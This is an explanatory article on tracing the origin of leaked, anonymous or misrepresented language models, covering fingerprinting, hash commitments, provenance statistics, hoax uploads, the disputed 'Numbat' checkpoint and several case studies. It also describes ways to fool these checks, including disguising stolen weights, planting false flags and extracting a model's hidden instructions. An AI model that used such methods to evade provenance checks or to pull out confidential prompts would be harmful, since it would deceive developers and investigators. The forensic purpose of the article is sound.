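Both libraries consist mainly of open-weight models. OpenAI is on Cisco's list of publishers, but Cisco could fingerprint only the models whose weights OpenAI had released. A leaked closed model with no published relative would therefore not match anything in either library, and neither would a model from an unknown start-up.

An analyst might also be tempted to accept a weak match. Cisco's documentation suggests lowering the minimum score from 0.50 to 0.30 when a search returns few or no results, although it classes any score up to 0.65 as "not matched". For a leaked closed model, the longer list would contain only wrong names.

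Outsiders can build part of an entry for a closed model by collecting its answers, token counts and knowledge scores through its interface. They have to do this before a leak, because companies withdraw old models, and nobody can query them after that. They can't collect any of this data for a model that a company has used only internally.

### Adding closed models without publishing them

A developer could help others identify its model without releasing the weights. The options differ in what they reveal and whom others would have to trust:

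| Method | What it reveals | Whom others must trust | Works on altered copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Almost nothing | The developer, to hash the real model | No |
| Published fingerprint | Some information about the weights | The developer, to use the real model | Usually |
| Fingerprint deposited with a third party | The same, but only to the third party | The developer and the third party | Usually |
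| Comparison by a third party with the weights | Everything, to the third party | The developer and the third party | Usually |
| Comparison under encryption | Only the result, if queries are limited | The developer, to use the real model | Usually |

A developer can publish a hash of a model's files, which commits it to their contents without disclosing them. If an exact copy leaks, anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes free software for signing a model's hash, so that users can check both the files and the signer. The signature shows that the signer vouched for the files, but someone could sign a model that another company trained.

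A hash commitment can't identify a copy once anyone has altered it. Changing one weight out of 70 billion produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that the other weights are the same. If Mistral had published a hash of its original 16-bit model, Miqu's quantized files would not have matched it. Hashing each tensor separately would help if the leaker had changed only a few layers, but quantization changes most of the large tensors.

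The commitment can still help in a later dispute. The developer can show the original weights to an examiner, who checks them against the old hash and then measures their similarity to the leaked copy. Because the hash dates from before the leak, the developer can't have made those weights from the leaked files.

Similar models have similar fingerprints, so a fingerprint can survive changes to the weights, but it also reveals more about the model. One of Cisco's signals uses the weights of the small normalization layers directly, so publishing it might disclose a small part of the model. Anyone disguising a stolen copy could also use a published fingerprint to check how closely the copy still matches. Depositing the fingerprint privately avoids this, but others then have to trust whoever holds it. In either case, the developer could submit a false fingerprint unless it included a zero-knowledge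 proof like the one Zeng and colleagues proposed.

Encryption could keep the weights secret even from the examiner. Some encryption schemes let a computer multiply encrypted numbers by known ones and add up the products without decrypting them, which is most of the calculation for cosine similarity. Suppose the developer's secret fingerprint is (3, −1, 2, 5) and the leaked model's is (3.1, −0.9, 2.1, 4.8). The examiner calculates the sum of the products in encrypted form, and the developer decrypts only the total, 38.4. But a dishonest examiner could submit (1, 0, 0, 0) and get back 3, the first secret number, and three more queries like this would reveal the rest. The system would have to restrict what examiners can submit, or tell them only whether the models match.

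### False matches in a large library

Suppose a library contains 2,000 models, and a test wrongly matches unrelated models 0.1 per cent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match is 0.999^2,000, or about 14 per cent. An unknown model unrelated to anything in the library therefore has an 86 per cent chance of at least one false match, and will get two on average. If the unknown model's parent is in the library and the test finds it, the analyst should expect about three matches, only one of them right.

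Real comparisons aren't independent, because libraries contain many closely related models. In the extreme case, the 2,000 models might form 100 families of 20, and an unknown model might match either all of a family or none of it. The average number of false matches would still be two, but the chance of getting any would be only 9.5 per cent. False matches would come in groups of 20 and would appear to confirm one another.

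The simplest correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false match by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent across 2,000 comparisons, the risk for each must be no more than one in 40,000. The p-values that Zhu and colleagues obtained for related models are far below this limit. If a test relies on a similarity threshold, its error rate has to be established by experiment, which would take about 120,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models without a single false match.

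Cisco's test was far smaller. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports a precision of 98.1 per cent and a recall of 94.6 per cent on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. These figures correspond to 52 correct matches, three missed matches and one false match. One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8 per cent, which would produce about 36 false matches in a library of 2,000. Because this estimate rests on a single error, the true rate could be much lower or higher. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to weight each signal, so the kit may do worse on new models. The kit's Hugging Face page warns against treating its scores as legal proof of lineage.

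### Returning a set of candidates

Investigators can compare the candidates with one another instead of using a fixed threshold. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that gives the models random unfinished sentences and counts how often the suspected parent and the unknown model choose the same next token. The method accepts the parent only if it agrees with the unknown model significantly more often than each of a group of unrelated control models does. In tests on more than 600 small models, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships.

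A model may have several ancestors, however, so Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together and return a set, which can be empty. They give every model the same prompts, measure how far each candidate's responses are from the unknown model's, and find the candidate that is closest relative to the average. They then shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt, to see how often chance alone makes some candidate stand out as much as the closest one did. If this happens in at most 5 per cent of the shuffles, they move the closest candidate into the set and test the remaining ones again. They stop when none of the remaining candidates stands out.

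Suppose an unknown model disagrees with candidates A, B, C, D and E on 40, 60, 79, 80 and 81 per cent of 1,000 prompts. The program removes A in the first round and B in the second. C is now the closest, but its disagreement rate is only one percentage point below the average of the last three, and chance would produce a gap that large in about half the shuffles. The program therefore returns A and B, which might be the model's parent and grandparent.

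Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing every true ancestor among the candidates. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unrelated models the set contains, and such a limit would matter more to a company accused of copying.

Qiu and colleagues used 455 models with up to about three billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set their method returned included both 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. In another test, when no true parent was present, methods that judged each candidate separately became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate was another chance of a false match. The new method's accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. These results may not hold for the much larger models that are likely to cause a dispute.

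The experiments support the method better than the proof does. The proof assumes that all true ancestors are equally close to the unknown model, but Qiu and colleagues found that grandparents are further away than parents. The proof also implies that p-values average 0.5 when all candidates are unrelated and equally distant. The reported average for unrelated candidates was above 0.85, so the test is evidently more cautious than the theory predicts.

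Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value supports a company's claim that it didn't copy any of the candidates. The score covers only models in the library, so a model derived from a stolen closed model, which the library would lack, could score as well as an original one.

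## Fabricated leaks and false flags

A leaked model that matches nothing in a reference library could come from a closed laboratory, or it could be a hoax. The files may not hold a trained model. They may hold a real model under a false name, as critics said of the service behind Reflection 70B in 2024. Someone may have planted clues that point to another developer, as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware did in 2018. Or somebody may have made an honest mistake, such as assuming that the tokenizer 152334H attached to Miqu was Mistral's own.

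An analyst can often show from the files alone that they contain no trained model, but it is much harder to tell a lie from a mistake. The service that advertised Llama 4 Maverick but apparently ran Gemma 4 may have been cheating its customers, or an employee may have loaded the wrong files, and the model's answers would be the same in either case.

### Uploads with nothing in them

Weight files in the safetensors format, the usual one on Hugging Face, begin with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format and dimensions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* explains how to download only the header and count the weights from it. The site uses the same method to display a model's size without reading the weights.

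A user called tsfrm exploited this with *vacuum-16t*, a model with 16.5 trillion declared weights, all of them zero. This put it above every real model in the site's ranking by size. The upload system sends identical blocks of data only once, so tsfrm had to upload only about 692 kilobytes to publish 8.25 terabytes of zeros. *leviathan-19t* raised the record to 19 trillion, and Solenopsisbot reached 1.2 quadrillion with *NullNet Mini* by having the site make 9,999 copies of one file.

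Random weights can make a fake more convincing because they load and run like real ones. *deepseek v4 tiny random bf16* is a tiny model for testing software, with 339,037 untrained weights. Its page warns that its text has no useful meaning and that the architecture's name doesn't mean it contains any of DeepSeek's weights. Tom9000 offered random weights as *not-chameleon-7b*, jokingly denying that they were Meta's Chameleon model. Either could mislead someone who saw only the file names.

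Aleem complained in *Irresponsible*, on leviathan's page, that uploading empty models abused the size ranking. A user defending the upload replied that a model's declared size is no evidence of training. Another user suggested that the site's list of trending models was a better guide to useful models.

However, attackers can manipulate that list too. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a malicious repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had reached the top of it. It impersonated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before for finding personal information in text, and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Its instructions included running a script, which on Windows installed software that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated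 these numbers. The security firm HiddenLayer, which analysed the attack, linked it to six other repositories, some with Qwen, DeepSeek or Claude in their names.

A repository's popularity is not evidence that its files are genuine or safe. An analyst should read the code before running any of it, and then run it on an isolated machine.

### The Numbat upload

In November 2026, burner22 published what they claimed was a checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model, under the codename "numbat". According to the description, the model has about 14 trillion weights and was 1,830,000 steps into a pre-training run of about 1.96 million. The repository included a tokenizer with 131,072 tokens, code for running the model, the last 400 or so steps of a training log, and a metadata file with the checkpoint's location and some test results. burner22 refused to explain how they had obtained the files.

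The codename, Numbat, was the main argument for believing the claim. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. One comment in the code read "Remove this section when we launch numbat". Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* quoted the comment, and *Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentioned an unreleased model called Numbat. By November, anyone who had followed the story could have used the name.

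The comment even counts slightly against the claim. If Anthropic was preparing for Numbat's launch in March, it would be surprising if the model were still in pre-training in November. But programmers can write such comments long before a launch, and the upload's description doesn't give the checkpoint's date.

burner22 also argued that the architecture was what one would expect from Anthropic's next model. Anthropic doesn't publish the architecture of its Claude models, so outsiders have nothing to compare it with. The upload combines published techniques, including the multi-head latent attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A forger could have chosen them as easily as Anthropic could.

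The rest of the argument was that the files are internally consistent, because the tensors match the index and the 4-bit values fit their scales. But any correct quantization program produces consistent files, whether the weights are trained or random. The zeros in *vacuum-16t* also pass the format's checks. Outsiders can't check the claim that the rounding errors stay within the proper limits, because the repository doesn't include the original weights.

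The number format is also a little odd. The upload uses NVFP4, a 4-bit Nvidia format that needs the company's Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. burner22 claimed that Anthropic quantized its checkpoints to test them on fewer of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and an Nvidia format isn't the obvious choice for Amazon's hardware. The claim could still be true, because software can expand the 4-bit values before each calculation and still save memory.

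### Whether the file sizes fit

NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits. As NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* explains, every block of 16 weights also shares an 8-bit scale. Each tensor has one further 32-bit scale, which is too small to matter here. The format therefore uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, or 0.5625 bytes. The upload's index gives a total of 7.72 trillion bytes:

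7.72 trillion / 0.5625 = 13.7 trillion weights

The figure of 13.7 trillion weights fits the claim of about 14 trillion, but Hugging Face's page for the upload displays only 6.8 trillion. The difference doesn't prove forgery, because genuine 4-bit models show the same discrepancy. A reply in *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models* explains that one byte holds two 4-bit weights. If the site counts each byte as one weight, it will display about half the true number, which here is about 6.9 trillion.

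Other ways of packing can produce an even larger error. TheBloke's *Falcon-180B-Chat-AWQ* is a 4-bit version of a model with 180 billion weights, but the site displays 25.7 billion because this version packs eight weights into each 32-bit number.

The site seems to count the scales as well as the packed weights, so packing doesn't explain the 6.8 trillion exactly. Pieh, in *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-NVFP4*, converted a model with 70 billion weights to the same format as Numbat, and the site displays 41 billion for it. Packing halves the 70 billion to 35 billion, and the scales add another 4.4 billion. The remainder probably comes from parts of the model that Pieh left in 16 bits. By the same rule, the site should display about 7.7 trillion for Numbat, one for each byte.

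The shortfall has at least two innocent explanations. burner22 wrote that the files were still uploading, and 680 of the planned 772 would give about 6.8 trillion. The site may also have left out Numbat's scales. For Pieh's model and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528-FP4*, it lists the 8-bit floating-point format that NVFP4 uses for scales, but it doesn't list that format for Numbat. Anyone could check by reading the headers, which are a tiny part of the files. The 6.8 trillion figure doesn't prove forgery. The 13.7 trillion figure isn't evidence that the model is real either, since a forger can make files of any size.

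### Telling trained weights from random ones

The most direct test is to measure the model's loss on ordinary text. For each token, the analyst takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages −ln *p* over the text. A typical untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss is about the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. For Numbat's tokenizer, that is

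ln 131,072 = 11.8

A good language model might have a loss of about 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14 per cent for the right token. The untrained model gives that token a probability of about one in 131,000. A page of text is enough to tell the two models apart. Training logs normally record the loss, so the analyst could also check whether the model's loss roughly matches the one in its log.

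Few people have a computer with enough memory to hold 7.72 terabytes, but testing the model on one page of text doesn't require that much. A program can load one layer from disk, run the text through it, then replace it with the next. At two gigabytes per second, reading all the files once would take a little over an hour. The analyst would first have to check or rewrite the uploader's code. The description tells users they can load the model with a setting that lets the repository's code run on their computer. New architectures often need this setting, but it creates the same kind of risk as the fake Privacy Filter's script.

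A cheaper test looks at the singular values, or pattern strengths, of the large matrices. Suppose a matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, with *m* at least as large as *n*, and contains independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Random-matrix theory predicts that nearly all the singular values will lie between

σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

For a 4096 by 1024 matrix with σ = 1, the range is 32 to 96. If training added a single pattern that changed a typical weight by about 0.1, nobody could see it in the individual weights, because it would contribute only about 1 per cent of the sum of their squares. But the pattern would have a strength of 0.1 × √(4096 × 1024), or about 200, and would push the largest singular value to about 213, far outside the random range.

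Rounding to 4 bits has little effect on this test, because it mostly adds a little noise. The analyst doesn't have to run the model and could start with a single file of about ten gigabytes. If all the large matrices stay within the range expected of random numbers, it is very unlikely that anyone trained them for 1.83 million steps. Values outside that range are weaker evidence that a model is real, because a forger could add patterns to random numbers.

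A checkpoint taken so late in pre-training should also write fluently, though it may continue a question instead of answering it. burner22 told users to expect raw output because the model had received no fine-tuning, which would explain an unhelpful answer but not gibberish. Analysts have to generate the text themselves, since a screenshot could come from any model. Even then, fluent text shows only that the files contain some trained model. A forger could hide a small public model among terabytes of filler, so analysts should still compare the layers with those of known models.

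### The alleged match with a random-number generator

The most serious allegation against Numbat is that its weights exactly match the output of a random-number generator. Such a program turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who uses the same program and seed gets the same sequence.

If other people can reproduce the match, it will be decisive. If two unrelated 4-bit weights agree one time in ten, the chance that 100 in a row agree is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if a critic tried all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, the chance of an accidental match would be only about 4 × 10⁻⁹¹.

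A real model's weights also start as the output of a random-number generator, but training changes them. The embedding rows for tokens that never occur in training may stay near their starting values, so the match should come from attention or feed-forward matrices. After 1.83 million steps of training, those would almost certainly not match the generator's output.

To let others check the result, the critic would have to publish the program and its version, the seed, the position in the sequence and the hash of the file. Anyone could then repeat the calculation in minutes without having to trust the critic. Failing to find a seed wouldn't show that the weights are genuine, because a forger could have used an unpredictable source of random numbers.

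No known statement from Anthropic or Hugging Face confirms or refutes the claim about the upload, and the alleged match remains unconfirmed. All the evidence for the claim would have been easy to produce, which is a good reason not to believe it yet but doesn't prove that the weights are random.

### What each clue costs to fake

A clue is useful if it is much more likely to appear in a genuine leak than in a forged one. Suppose nine in ten genuine leakers of Numbat and nine in ten forgers would use the codename. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the analyst learns nothing from the codename. Adding a log, a file path and some test results doesn't help much if a forger could have written them all in one afternoon.

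The cost of faking a clue is a rough guide to how often forgers will manage it. The cheapest come first:

| Clue | What a forger needs |
|---|---|
| Codename, description, training log, dates in the files | A text editor |
| Number of weights and layout of the tensors | A short program |
| Tokenizer and chat template supplied with the files | Copies of public files |
| Weights that descend from a company's public model | A free download of that model |
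| The name a model gives itself, or its refusals | A little fine-tuning |
| Writing style | Fine-tuning on many of the target's answers |
| Better performance than any public model | The resources of a leading laboratory, or a stolen model |
| Exact match with a company's private weights | The private weights |

Similar weights (fourth row) are the best evidence of a model's lineage, but they don't establish who developed it. To frame Meta, a forger could simply fine-tune Llama to do something objectionable, publish the result as a secret Meta project and rely on people to confuse the model's lineage with its developer.

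How much a forger would spend also depends on who they are. A prankster is unlikely to pay for fine-tuning on a large set of Claude's answers, but a state that wants to frame a rival could easily afford it. In some cases, a forger can remove or imitate the fingerprints described in earlier sections. Investigators therefore can't rule out a developer just because its fingerprint is missing, and when they find a match, they have to consider whether somebody planted it.

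Performance is the most useful clue for a case like Numbat. If the model ran and did better than every public model on new problems, a prank would be very hard to believe. That result still wouldn't show that Anthropic had trained the model, since several other companies might have been able to.

### False claims of ownership

Companies can also claim models they didn't make, for example to have a rival's product taken down. Many ownership tests use watermarks made of secret prompts and planted answers, and the owner claims any model that gives those answers.

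A dishonest company could use a test for planted answers to claim a rival's model as its own. It could give the rival's model thousands of strange prompts, keep the 100 with the most distinctive answers, and claim to have planted those answers. The model would pass the test perfectly even though the rival had developed it independently. To prevent this, a judge could accept only prompts and answers that the company had committed to, for example by publishing a hash of them, before the rival released its model.

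An early commitment is not enough if the company can choose prompts that make many independent models give the same wrong answer. Jian Liu and colleagues showed that false claims of this kind can succeed against ownership tests for image classifiers. The judge should therefore also run the prompts on several models known to be independent. If those models also give the planted answers, the test provides no evidence about copying.

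In 2025, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues proposed a signature that is much harder to forge, based on the last step of a language model's calculation. In that step, many models scale their internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere, and then multiply it by a matrix to get a score for each token. The matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so every set of scores the model produces lies on that ellipsoid.

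In a toy model with two internal numbers, *x* and *y*, the scaling might ensure that *x*² + *y*² = 1. If the matrix multiplies *x* by 3 and leaves *y* alone, the scores *a* and *b* always satisfy

(a/3)² + b² = 1

The scores (2.4, 0.6) fit because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. An imitation that gave (2.4, 0.9) would have the same top-scoring token, but it wouldn't fit because 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

An imitator who has only the model's outputs would first have to work out the ellipsoid, which takes far more data and computation than copying the model's style. For a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, the ellipsoid's equation has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, unknown coefficients. The imitator would need about that many sets of scores and then have to solve an equally large system of equations.

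If a company's service had returned detailed token probabilities before a leak, an analyst could check whether they fit the leaked model's ellipsoid. A close fit would be strong evidence that the files were authentic. But many services don't return enough probabilities for this check, and further training or quantization would shift the ellipsoid slightly. The signature also offers no protection for published weights, since anyone can copy the final matrix. Outsiders couldn't run the check on Numbat, because it is unreleased and has no public outputs.

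## How outsiders have identified anonymous and misrepresented models

Numbat's origin is still unconfirmed, but in several other cases the model's true origin became known after outsiders had named a developer. Those cases can be used to test how reliable the clues are. In most of them, outsiders could only query the model through an interface, but in two they could also download the weights and compare them with those of known models.

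### gpt2-chatbot and Pony Alpha

Developers sometimes offer the public a stealth model, one they run for a time without naming themselves. An early example, gpt2-chatbot, appeared in late April 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When users asked about its origin, its replies named OpenAI as its developer and GPT-4 as the model it was based on. This was weak evidence, because chatbots from many other companies gave similar answers. Users found a better clue when they noticed that, like OpenAI's own models, it had trouble with text containing the special tokens of OpenAI's tokenizer.

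Most people guessed that the anonymous model was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, though some thought it might be the old GPT-2 with newer training. The website withdrew it within days, and two models with similar names appeared in May. On 13 May OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and OpenAI employee William Fedus wrote that a version of it had been on the website as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Outsiders had named the right company about two weeks earlier, but they could not have known what OpenAI would call the product.

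Pony Alpha appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. According to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*, users suggested it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude. Two days after the launch, the blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) compared the service's token counts for 17 strings with those of four public tokenizers. The tokenizer of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched on 16 strings, Qwen 2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each.

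The gap is wider without the six strings that gave the same count with all four tokenizers. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched the service's count ten times, Qwen five, and DeepSeek and Llama four each. The clearest result came from a string made of two GLM special tokens. The service counted it as two tokens, as GLM-4's tokenizer does, while the others split it into six or eight.

The one mismatch was a row of three emoji, which took seven tokens instead of GLM-4's nine. davedean suggested that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer for a new model. The test could not distinguish one GLM version from another, so davedean chose GLM-5 because people expected Zhipu to release it that month. Zhipu did so on 11 February, five days after Pony Alpha appeared. Other clues were consistent with this: the model had called itself GLM in response to some prompts, its style resembled earlier GLM models,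 and the name "Pony" fit 2026, the Year of the Horse.

### Why Hunter Alpha looked like DeepSeek

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, and many people took it for DeepSeek's unreleased V4. NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*, a Reuters report, describes the evidence. In Reuters' tests, the model's replies described it as Chinese and put the end of its training data at May 2025, the same date that appeared in replies from DeepSeek's chatbot. Its profile page listed a trillion weights and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of up to a million tokens, both similar to what people expected of V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, considered its reasoning style "probably the strongest signal", because style is hard to disguise and reflects training.

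On 18 March, a week after Hunter Alpha launched, Xiaomi revealed that the model was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s following suspicions it was DeepSeek* reported the announcement.

All three clues had been less specific than they looked. The cutoff came from the model's own output, which is unreliable. The size and context window came from the profile page, and people compared them with rumours about V4, which DeepSeek had not released. Nobody had measured either model. The three matches also weren't independent evidence for DeepSeek, since any large new Chinese model might have had a similar size, context window and cutoff.

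Reasoning style was a better clue in principle, but it can pass from one company to another. Other developers could train on the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out, and people take methods with them when they change jobs. Luo Fuli, who led Xiaomi's team, had helped build R1 at DeepSeek. Either route could explain the resemblance, though there is no public evidence that either did.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, concluded before the announcement that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He said its token-related behaviour and architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's existing models. DeepSeek could have changed both for V4, so his evidence didn't rule the company out, but he claimed only that V4 was unlikely. He was right, and he had relied on the model's behaviour rather than its profile page. But NDTV's report doesn't mention any other candidate, so a reader could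 easily have dismissed his doubts.

Five months after the correction, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still wrongly referred to Hunter Alpha as V4's debut, and treated this as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek had made another anonymous model.

### Ox Alpha and the Microsoft theory

That model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It accepted text, images and video, and had a context window of about a million tokens. The early evidence pointed to Z.ai. The newsletter listed matching token counts, similar handling of video, nearly identical answers and Z.ai's earlier use of an "Alpha" codename. Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* adds that somebody sent a deliberately faulty request, and the error message contained internal details that pointed to Z.ai.

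In a second reading of the tokenizer, Robert Lukoszko matched it to Microsoft's Phi and MAI models and ruled out the leading Chinese laboratories, according to the technology site tbreak. The newsletter reported that Ox Alpha used OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, which weakened the theories that the model was Chinese. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, quoted the analyst Andrew Curran as saying that people seemed "less sure of anything" than the night before.

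Even a correct match with cl100k would not have ruled out a Chinese developer. Alibaba extended this tokenizer for Qwen, and *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes another Chinese model whose developer added Chinese words and characters to cl100k. davedean's results for Pony Alpha suggest how an analyst who tested mostly English text could have mistaken a GLM tokenizer for OpenAI's. GLM-4's tokenizer gave the same token counts as Qwen's and Llama 3's, which both extend cl100k, on every test string of ordinary English or code. Its counts differed from both on other strings, including a long number and a Russian phrase.

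Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, found another way to get a false match. Xi sent the same prompts to Ox Alpha and to known models on 23 August and subtracted the token counts. A shared tokenizer should give the same difference for every prompt. These were some of the results:

| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on three short prompts | Difference on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
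| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short prompts alone, Step-3.7-Flash looked exactly like a relative, and the other two were close enough for a lenient analyst to accept. Longer texts in English and Chinese ruled out all three.

When Xi repeated four of the prompts on the named model after its release, each took exactly 75 fewer tokens than it had on the anonymous model. The 75 extra tokens probably came from an instruction to hide the model's name. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports that the firm got the model to reveal its hidden instructions, which were 56 words long, and then to identify itself as GLM. With punctuation, 56 English words would come to roughly 75 tokens.

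Xi also compared Ox Alpha's listed specifications with all 422 entries in OpenRouter's catalogue. Forty-eight entries had the same context window, six of those also had the same maximum output, and three of those six also had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest". Xi then compared input types and counted the single remaining entry as a unique match. But GLM-5.3's entry didn't list video, so the remaining entry was apparently Ox Alpha itself. The previous step is more useful as evidence because it left only GLM models besides Ox Alpha.

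On 26 August, six days after the launch, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. It published the weights the same day, as SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported. Xi's logs from 23 August support attributing the model to the GLM-5.3 line, though Xi had not predicted the Flash version. Xi also did not publish a prediction before the announcement, which makes the evidence for the method weaker than it would otherwise be.

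Two other clues were less precise. Another analyst's test of the model's knowledge pointed to the older GLM-5, and the listed context window of 1,048,576 tokens didn't match the released model's 1,310,720. An analyst who required an exact match on specifications would have rejected the right answer.

The architecture could have misled people more seriously. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes the model as combining a Kimi-style attention design, after Moonshot's model, with DeepSeek-style components. Even someone who had worked out the architecture through the interface could have named Moonshot or DeepSeek as the developer.

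### Reflection 70B

Some models are released with a false account of their origin. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he described as a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to notice and correct its own mistakes. He claimed its scores rivalled those of the best closed models. People who downloaded the weights got much worse results, and Shumer blamed a faulty upload.

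Outsiders then compared the uploaded weights with Meta's and found that the model was much closer to Llama 3 70B than to Llama 3.1 70B, with the kind of small changes that a low-compute fine-tuning method would make. This was good evidence that the claimed base was wrong, but not that anyone had lied. Both Llama models were free to download, so there was little to gain from naming the wrong one, and somebody may have confused them.

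The more serious accusation concerned a hosted version that Shumer offered to testers, which performed better than the downloaded weights. Users reported that it sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, which proved little by itself. They also reported that it left the word "Claude" out of answers that should have contained it, which suggested that somebody had added a filter to hide the name. Some found that its outputs stopped where Claude's tokenizer would have reached the length limit, a test that didn't depend on the model's answers about itself.

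In October 2024 Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, reported in a post-mortem that a bug in his testing code had inflated some of the original scores. He denied having put another company's model behind the service. Outsiders can still repeat the comparison of the weights, because many people have copies, but not the tests of the service, which changed within days and no longer exists. The accusation about Claude therefore remains unproven.

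Two experiments by Xi show what such tests can detect. In one, a service claimed to run GLM-5.3 but sent the questions to Kimi and forged the token counts. The service passed the token test, but its answers named Kimi or Moonshot, which a more careful cheat could have filtered out. In the other, the service secretly switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini. Its token counts had matched those of genuine GLM-5.3 on all five prompts before the switch, but afterward the differences ranged from −7 to 23. A tester can therefore catch a switch by repeating the same prompts over time, and saved results would be useful in a later dispute.

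False labels seem to be common among resellers. Xi cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 45.83 per cent of fingerprint checks failed. Some failures may be errors in the fingerprinting method, which, as discussed earlier, is less reliable on altered or unfamiliar models, so the figure does not measure the rate of fraud.

### Llama3-V

In late May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed to have trained it from Meta's Llama 3 for less than $500. Critics soon accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had published earlier that month.

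Llama3-V had almost the same code and configuration as the Chinese team's model, apart from some renamed variables, and its tokenizer included special tokens that the Chinese team had added. This showed that Llama3-V's developers had used the team's files, but not that they had copied the model's weights. A general similarity in the weights would also have been hard to interpret, because both models descended from Llama 3.

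The Chinese team had better evidence. It had trained MiniCPM to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts in ancient Chinese script from about 300 BC, using images it had scanned and labelled itself and had not published. Llama3-V could also read the slips, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Two models trained separately might both learn the right readings, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, because there are many ways to misread a character.

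Within about a week of the release, two of Llama3-V's three developers had apologized and withdrawn the model. The unpublished data had worked like a watermark, although nobody had intended it as one. It was harder to explain away than a style or a name, because the developers had no obvious way to get it except from the other model.

This kind of evidence works only if the accuser can show that it held the data before the suspect model appeared and that nobody else could have obtained it. Otherwise a company could falsely claim a rival's model, as it could with a test for planted answers.

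### Which clues proved right

The "time" column runs from the model's release to the developer's confirmation or admission:

| Model | Main guesses or original claim | Answer | Time | Best clues | Misleading or weak clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-2 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least for one later version | About two weeks | Special tokens | Its name |
| Pony Alpha | GLM-5, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or Claude | Zhipu's GLM-5 | 5 days | Token counts, expected release date | None that stood out |
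| Hunter Alpha | DeepSeek V4 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days | Token behaviour, which counted against DeepSeek | Stated cutoff, size, reasoning style |
| Ox Alpha | Z.ai's GLM or Microsoft's MAI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days | Token counts on long texts, server error | Resemblance to OpenAI's tokenizer |
| Reflection 70B | Claimed as a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B | Weights from Llama 3 70B; hosted model disputed | No full admission | Comparison of weights | The name the hosted version gave |
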